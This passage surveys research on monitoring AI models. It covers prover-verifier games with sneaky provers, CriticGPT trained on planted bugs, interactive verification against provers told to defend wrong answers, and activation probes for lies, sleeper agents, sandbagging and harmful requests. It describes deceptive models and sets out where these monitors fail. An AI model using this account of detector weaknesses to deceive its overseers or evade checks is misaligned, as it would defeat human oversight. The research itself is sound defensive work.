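The number of steps measures how much work an attacker needs, not the verifier's detection rate. In a test closer to ordinary use, the researchers gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the helpful prover, and its top choice was right more often in later rounds. The errors in these wrong solutions weren't planted, so the result suggests that training against planted errors also helped with ordinary mistakes.

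This result is not conclusive, because the verifier and the prover both changed in each round. Some of the gain may have come from the prover writing more clearly. The test also left out problems for which the researchers couldn't collect enough wrong solutions, so it provides little evidence about the rarest mistakes.

### What human judges could spot

The researchers also tested whether solutions that were easy for a small verifier to check were easy for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements.

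When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the judges became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover from the game, the judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

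The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution and became less accurate in later rounds. The decline could mean that errors that fool the verifier also fool people, but the judges may have become tired or careless, because they saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

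### Known answers and a shared model family

The game requires problems with known answers. The researchers knew the answer to every problem, so the verifier had reliable outcome labels, apart from a few possible mistakes in the problems that ChatGPT generated. Nobody has known answers for a long research argument or a plan whose results will take years to appear. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers might also work on subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

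An answer key also checks only the answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. In Kim and Lee's library example, the honest model's final version lists 42 and 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version lists the same two numbers and answers 126. The two solutions get opposite labels even though their arguments are practically identical, so a verifier has to work out the missing step itself to tell them apart.

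The other condition is that the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, which has the advantage of keeping the reckless policy close to the ordinary one. Kirchner and colleagues also define a reliable verifier as one that resists provers from the same family as the helpful one. That definition makes sense for a developer who knows which model will write the solutions, but it leaves open whether the verifier would catch errors by people, another company's model or a more capable successor.

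Planted errors can differ from honest ones even when the provers come from the same model family. Training selects sneaky errors that convince the verifier, but a helpful prover can misread a question in ways that no sneaky prover learned to produce. The test on the helpful prover's own mistakes is therefore stronger evidence than the verifier's resistance to new sneaky provers.

### Separating solving from explaining

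Kim and Lee, at KAIST, tried to remove the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a *solver* for correctness alone, then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's working in a form the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

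The sneaky translator receives the true answer so that it can reliably produce a wrong one without first solving the problem. This makes planted errors easier to produce, but it may also make them less like honest errors, since a model that makes an honest mistake doesn't have the right answer.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the game's equilibria, assuming that the verifier commits to a scoring rule first and the translator then makes its best response. The players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier fully accepts every correct solution the faithful translator writes and scores every possible wrong solution zero. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their game, but there an equilibrium also requires the helpful prover to be right every time. Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and both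 proofs assume that the players can follow any conceivable rule, which real networks can't.

The experiment used a solver and translator with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the original model solved 9.6% and the trained solver 57.0%. The solver and translator together solved 56.9%, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover that Kim and Lee trained in the original game solved only 22.3%.

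That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the roles. Kim and Lee report that the gap in the original study was between about 60% and 80%. They also acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could partly explain its low score.

There is little evidence that the new verifier is a better monitor. The sneaky translator needed more steps to produce convincing errors in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become somewhat more robust. But Kim and Lee ran no study with human judges, and the 99.8% rate of keeping the solver's answer doesn't measure how many errors the verifier catches.

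One clear advantage of their training data is that it includes faithful translations of the solver's honest mistakes as well as sneaky ones. The solver was 57% accurate in the test. If it did as well on the verifier's problems, about 43% of the faithful translations would be wrong, and a verifier that just learned to recognise which role had written a solution would do badly.

In the original game, errors from every earlier round were reused with equal weight. Kim and Lee instead double the weight with each round, so by round 8 the newest translations make up about half of the verifier's examples and those from the untrained translator about 0.2%. This gives the verifier less protection against forgetting early tricks.

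### Bugs that people planted

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor called CriticGPT, a language model from the GPT-4 family, to read computer code and comment on the problems it finds. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers replaced that critic with a newer one twice, which made the process a slow form of alternating training.

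The same contractors then compared several critiques of the edited code and judged whether each had found the planted bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model rated highly. Because the contractors had planted a bug, they knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention, even if they might not know everything wrong with the code.

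CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. The researchers estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, using ChatGPT code in which an earlier reviewer had found a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's at the same rate. These figures don't measure how often CriticGPT detected bugs. The paper attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT's critiques containing fewer invented problems and trivial complaints.

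CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The worked example with speeding and late braking predicts this effect when the mix of training failures differs from the real one. On natural bugs, the basic version could be less thorough than ChatGPT, though the researchers also attributed this to its greater caution and shorter training. They improved it by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward model score after adding a bonus for each problem listed. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques reported more real bugs but also more invented ones.

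Training on planted bugs helped CriticGPT find natural ones. When the researchers left planted bugs out of the training data, its performance fell sharply on both kinds, according to ratings by GPT-4. On natural bugs, CriticGPT was also better at finding real problems and avoiding false ones than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

People had already caught all the natural bugs in this test, which were easier to spot and less severe than the planted ones. To look for errors that people had missed, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. So CriticGPT can find natural errors that people overlook,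 though some of the 24% may be cases where a convincing but mistaken critique misled the reviewer.

In a harder test of an early version of the critic, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem and had to pick the one that worked. The critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that giving the critic only one attempt at a critique was too little, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a working solution to each problem.

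McAleese and colleagues also checked whether signs of editing gave away the answer, a weakness that may have affected Redwood's filter. They trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, and small ones struggled, so the edits left no obvious traces. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A monitor that has to name the problem can evidently find errors missed by one trained only to give a score.

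The researchers suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, because those bugs should more closely resemble a model's natural mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues similarly propose that their sneaky prover could supply errors for training critics.

### A successor in everyday use

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that builds on CriticGPT. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. They report training it specifically for review but do not say whether that training included planted bugs.

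The researchers deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would waste two hours of a programmer's time, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a more sensitive checker for training, where false alarms don't waste programmers' time. They warn against using one verifier for both purposes, partly because a code generator may learn to satisfy the training checker in ways that make its code harder to review.

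By October 2025, the system was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code.

Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the reviewer works about equally well on human-written code and Codex's code, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they watch for signs that the generator is learning to avoid its own checks. The share of useful comments is a poor measure of such avoidance, because it can stay the same while the reviewer misses more bugs. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's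 code. But the test used only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't reveal bugs that both versions of the reviewer miss.

### A verifier with no special training

Developers can also use a language model that hasn't been trained on failures to check another model's arguments. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The prover gives an answer and supports it with claims that the verifier can check. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part of the argument. The exchange can last up to 12 rounds.

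In the stress test, the researchers gave the prover the correct answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond collection and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The "naive" prover argued for a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also told the "strategic" prover that the verifier was a smaller model, and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. They didn't tell the verifier about either prover's instructions.

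The table compares the results with those from runs in which the same prover answered honestly. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

| Questions and prover | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, naive deception | 12 of 198 (6%) | not tested |
| GPQA, strategic deception | 18 of 198 (9%) | not tested |
| GPQA, honest | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
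| Humanity's Last Exam, honest | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

The difference between the two deceptive provers could easily be chance (p = 0.307). Zhang and colleagues caution that two strategies don't cover everything a prover might try, so neither figure is an upper limit on how often a more inventive prover would succeed. They wrote the provers' instructions themselves and, unlike Kirchner and colleagues, didn't train either prover against the verifier.

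Both deceptive tests contained only wrong answers, so they cannot measure the verifier's false alarm rate. In the honest GPQA runs, this verifier accepted only two thirds of the correct answers.

Honest mistakes got past the verifier more often than deliberate ones. There were only 47 honest mistakes, so the true rate at which the verifier misses them could be from about 7% to 28%, and the difference may be partly luck. It may also reflect the choice of questions, because the prover made its honest mistakes mostly on hard questions but had to defend a wrong answer to every question in the deceptive tests. Either way, a developer who used the deceptive tests to predict how many honest mistakes the verifier would miss would have predicted too few.

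On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. With a more capable pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier (Gemini) accepted 74% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones on the same questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), an earlier paper on the same kind of exchange, gives a likely reason for the weaker verifier's failure. A verifier can miss a flawed argument, or reject a sound one, when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

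Zhang and colleagues also show how a verifier could have a guarantee against every strategy, using checks with a known chance of exposing an error whatever the prover says. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) gives a third. The verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A false claim passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing five independent checks is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. The verifier gets this guarantee without studying the prover's habits. But the verifier in the stress test chose its own challenges and had no such checks, and nobody knows how to construct them for most arguments about science.

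## Detectors trained on language models made to lie or misbehave

The verifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained receives only the prover's text. Developers who run a language model themselves can also record its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes and generates text. To create a close equivalent of the reckless driver, they instruct a model to lie or fine-tune it (train it further) until it does. They then train a detector on the activations that accompany the lies. Because the detector doesn't rely on the wording, it could in principle catch a lie that sounds plausible.

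### How a linear probe works

The most common detector of this kind is a *linear probe*, which is just a weighted sum of activations. Building one takes four steps.

1. Run the model on honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations at one layer of the network for each *token* (a word or part of a word). Each record is a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Average the records over the answer to get a single list, z.
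3. Fit one weight per number, plus a constant, so that dishonest answers score high and honest ones score low.
4. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of ordinary honest answers, such as 1%, score above it.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the score as

$$s=w_0+\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{w},$$

where w₀ is the constant and **w** holds the weights. Suppose a toy network has two activations, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. An answer with activations 2 and −1 scores −1 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts to a probability of 0.82. The calculation costs almost nothing because the model has already produced the activations.

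### Apollo's probe and Anthropic's

Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the probe's training data works. The researchers insert the same simple factual statement as the model's answer to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so the activations stop at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false. Because the answers are identical, the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The labels record only which prompt the model received, so they are source labels.

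The tests were much more realistic than the training data. They included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests. The original paper also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* and could match that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The detector scores each answer by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless answers. Setting the threshold from the averages instead lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC cannot reveal such an error because it does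 not depend on the threshold.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) had reported an even higher AUROC a year earlier, above 0.99, for a probe that predicted when "sleeper agents" would misbehave. Anthropic had trained these models to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt made them pursue a harmful hidden goal. The researchers trained the probe on generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one copy and no in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

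This result is encouraging because the developers needed no examples of the failure to train the probe. But an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a low false alarm rate. If 1% of ordinary answers scored above every harmful one and the other 99% scored below them all, the AUROC would be 0.99, yet a threshold that allowed only 0.5% false alarms would catch no harmful answers. The researchers also planted the behaviour themselves, and their training may have made the trigger stand out more in the activations than a naturally acquired habit would.

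### From one kind of lie to another

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's method to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and tested the resulting probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one in which the prompt pressured it to say something false, meaning that the probe usually rated honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. On a sandbagging test, the AUROC was 0.518.

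The activations did contain the missing information. When the researchers trained a probe on part of each collection and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. But training on one kind of deception didn't show which activations mattered for another.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out what affected performance. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the result fits equally well with a probe that detects the instruction and would respond to it even if the model then told the truth.

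The researchers also wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each collection raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. They made that choice after seeing the results, so some of the gain is luck. A single probe they selected beforehand reached 0.721.

Kretschmar and colleagues built a larger test, Liars' Bench (2025), with 72,863 honest and lying answers from four models. Cooney and colleagues report that both kinds of detector tested on it, including Apollo's probe, were close to guessing in many settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect lies about hazardous knowledge. Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on another part of the benchmark that uses the same source of hazardous questions,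 and it contradicted 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. But they failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of a truthful answer. A probe trained on this reversed setting had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. This score is well below chance, which suggests that the probe had learned a feature associated with lying in the reversed setting but with honesty in the others.

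Changing only the topic of the lie is a much easier test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on models of that size did no better than chance at recognising deceptive arguments, although probes on larger models that reason before answering exceeded 90% accuracy. The two tasks differ, but the poor results on small models are another reason to suspect that the template helped the probe in *Rift*.

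There is little evidence that training on more varied lies reliably helps. Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe with the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues. The median *balanced accuracy* over their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that pass, and guessing scores 0.5. *The Geometry of Lies* cites a more hopeful result from Ying and colleagues (2026), whose probe trained on several settings together did about as well as the best probe trained on a single setting. That is useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which setting is best.

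### Falsehood or instruction?

A probe could have learned to detect lies, or only the instruction to lie. An experiment has to vary the instruction and the truth of the answer independently to tell which.

| Instruction | Answer | Probe that detects lies | Probe that detects the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | No alarm | No alarm |
| Be honest | False, and the model knows it | Alarm | No alarm |
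| Lie | True | No alarm | Alarm |
| Lie | False, and the model knows it | Alarm | Alarm |

Tests that include only the first and last rows can't distinguish the two probes. Distinguishing them requires comparing true and false answers given under the same instruction.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison using roles instead of explicit instructions to lie. They told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers that fitted the character. The researchers count these answers as lies because the model contradicts them when it responds as an ordinary assistant. At first, the true answers came from the model in its usual role, so the prompt alone was enough to predict whether an answer was a lie. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same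 flat-earther prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly under this condition.

That result doesn't show what the failing probes had learned, because after a flat-earther prompt a true answer is also unlikely and out of character, and a probe might respond to either property. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests, in which truth conflicts with likelihood, with the character's beliefs or with obedience. In the obedience test, for example, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions, passed all three, though the same researchers designed both the tests and the probe.

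*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the reverse control, which varies the instruction but uses inserted answers that make no true or false claim. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions still succeeded, so a high AUROC on that task isn't evidence of lie detection. When the model wrote its own answers in the paper's game, such probes didn't consistently rank its lies above its honest answers.

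A probe can also detect a lie from activations that play no part in producing it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found cases in which the activations that reveal deception differed from those that control it.

### Models trained to lie

Fine-tuning introduces another possible shortcut, because it may leave traces in the activations that have nothing to do with lying. It also makes the labels less certain. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

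They therefore trained 13 new models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating a sentence about the user's day into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only cases where this reasoning showed that the model knew the truth.

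The test also included questions that the same models answered honestly, such as ones about the user's age or hair colour. These control for traces of fine-tuning, because a probe that detected only those traces would flag the honest answers along with the lies and score 0.5.

Cooney and colleagues compared Apollo's probe with two other detectors. *Unrelated Questions* asks the model 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions after its answer and looks for a pattern in how strongly it favours yes or no. *Did-You-Lie*, their own method, asks the model whether it lied and applies a probe to the activations at its reply. Some lying models in the training data confess and others deny lying, so an honest model and a lying one can both answer "no", and the probe has to tell them apart by more than that word. The table gives medians for prompted lies and for lies that the models had been trained to tell.

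| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe could still separate the trained lies from honest answers to some extent, but its threshold no longer worked well for them. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold for 1% false alarms on answers to ordinary requests. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe detected about 5% of the lies.

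Prompted and trained lies also differed in subject, so the table doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the drop. To test this, the researchers gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in its prompt. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on these prompted lies, so its lower score on the models trained to keep the same secret is probably an effect of fine-tuning. Apollo's probe scored only 0.50 on the prompted lies, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

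A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. The detector would be much less useful with a model that did not write out its reasoning.

Probes may detect lies more easily in larger and newer models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But this result covers only prompted lies, and Cooney and colleagues have no comparable evidence for models trained to lie.

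### Does a probe add anything to the model's own refusals?

Researchers also use probes to detect harmful requests. Most language models already refuse many such requests, so researchers can compare a probe with a baseline that counts each refusal as an alarm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) makes this comparison for 15 open models and 38 ways of reading their activations.

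The researchers tested the monitors on 2,248 requests reworded to be misleading. Some harmful requests came with a respectable justification, and some harmless ones sounded alarming, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The models refused about 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and then compared detection rates. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

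| Detector | Harmful requests detected |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the linear probe | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

*Latent Guard*, an existing method, compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. It did much better with activations taken just before the reply than with those taken at the end of the request, but the later activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

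Mishra and colleagues tested whether a monitor's score depended on the request or on the coming refusal by looking at requests that one model refused and another answered. Suppose the score depends only on the request and, 60% of the time, ranks a request that model A refused above one that A answered. For model B, which answered what A refused and refused what A answered, the rate must be 40%, so the two rates add up to 1. If each model's score follows its own refusals, the sum is higher, and the excess over 1 measures how closely the monitor tracks them. The excess was about 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply. Every monitor with an excess of 0.25 or more outperformed the refusals, typically by 4 to 10 percentage points. None with an excess of 0.18 or less clearly did, and no monitor fell in between.

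The apparent gain also came partly from how the researchers counted refusals. A program looked for standard phrases and missed refusals that were worded differently. When the researchers checked 135 replies to harmful requests that the program had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the gain probably came from detecting refusals the program had missed.

Probes may still be useful despite these results, because the comparison treats a monitor as a replacement for refusals, while in practice it would work alongside them. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests that had a respectable justification, and most of the monitors caught more, up to 26% when they read the end of the request. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class also did far better than refusals when the only harmless requests were the alarming-sounding ones. But with the threshold chosen for those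 requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack. The study covered only fairly simple probes at two positions in the text, so a more elaborate one might do better.

Some favourable results look less impressive beside this comparison. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small network that reads the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. It detected 98.5% of harmful prompts in one collection and 81.4% in each of two others, but its training and test prompts came from the same collections. Under similar conditions, Mishra and colleagues found that nearly every detector worked, including a classifier that only counts words and word pairs, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Oldfield and colleagues added products of activations to the weighted sum used by linear probes, which raised accuracy by up to 10% for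 some categories of harmful request, but their training and test prompts also came from a single collection.

*AERIC* (2026) is stronger evidence in favour of probes because its monitor was trained on openly harmful text and tested on conversations in which the harm was only implied. Its AUROC was 0.71 on one collection and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.68 and 0.82 for a separate safety filter. The monitor slowed the language model by 2.3%, while the filter slowed it by 79%. The monitor scores the answer as the model generates it, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding about requests. However, the paper doesn't compare the monitor with the model's own refusals.

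Mishra and colleagues don't test lies either. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the model whether it had lied and treat a confession as an alarm. Cooney and colleagues didn't include this detector, but they measured false confessions. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The result of comparing a probe with this method at the same false alarm rate would therefore depend heavily on which model was questioned.
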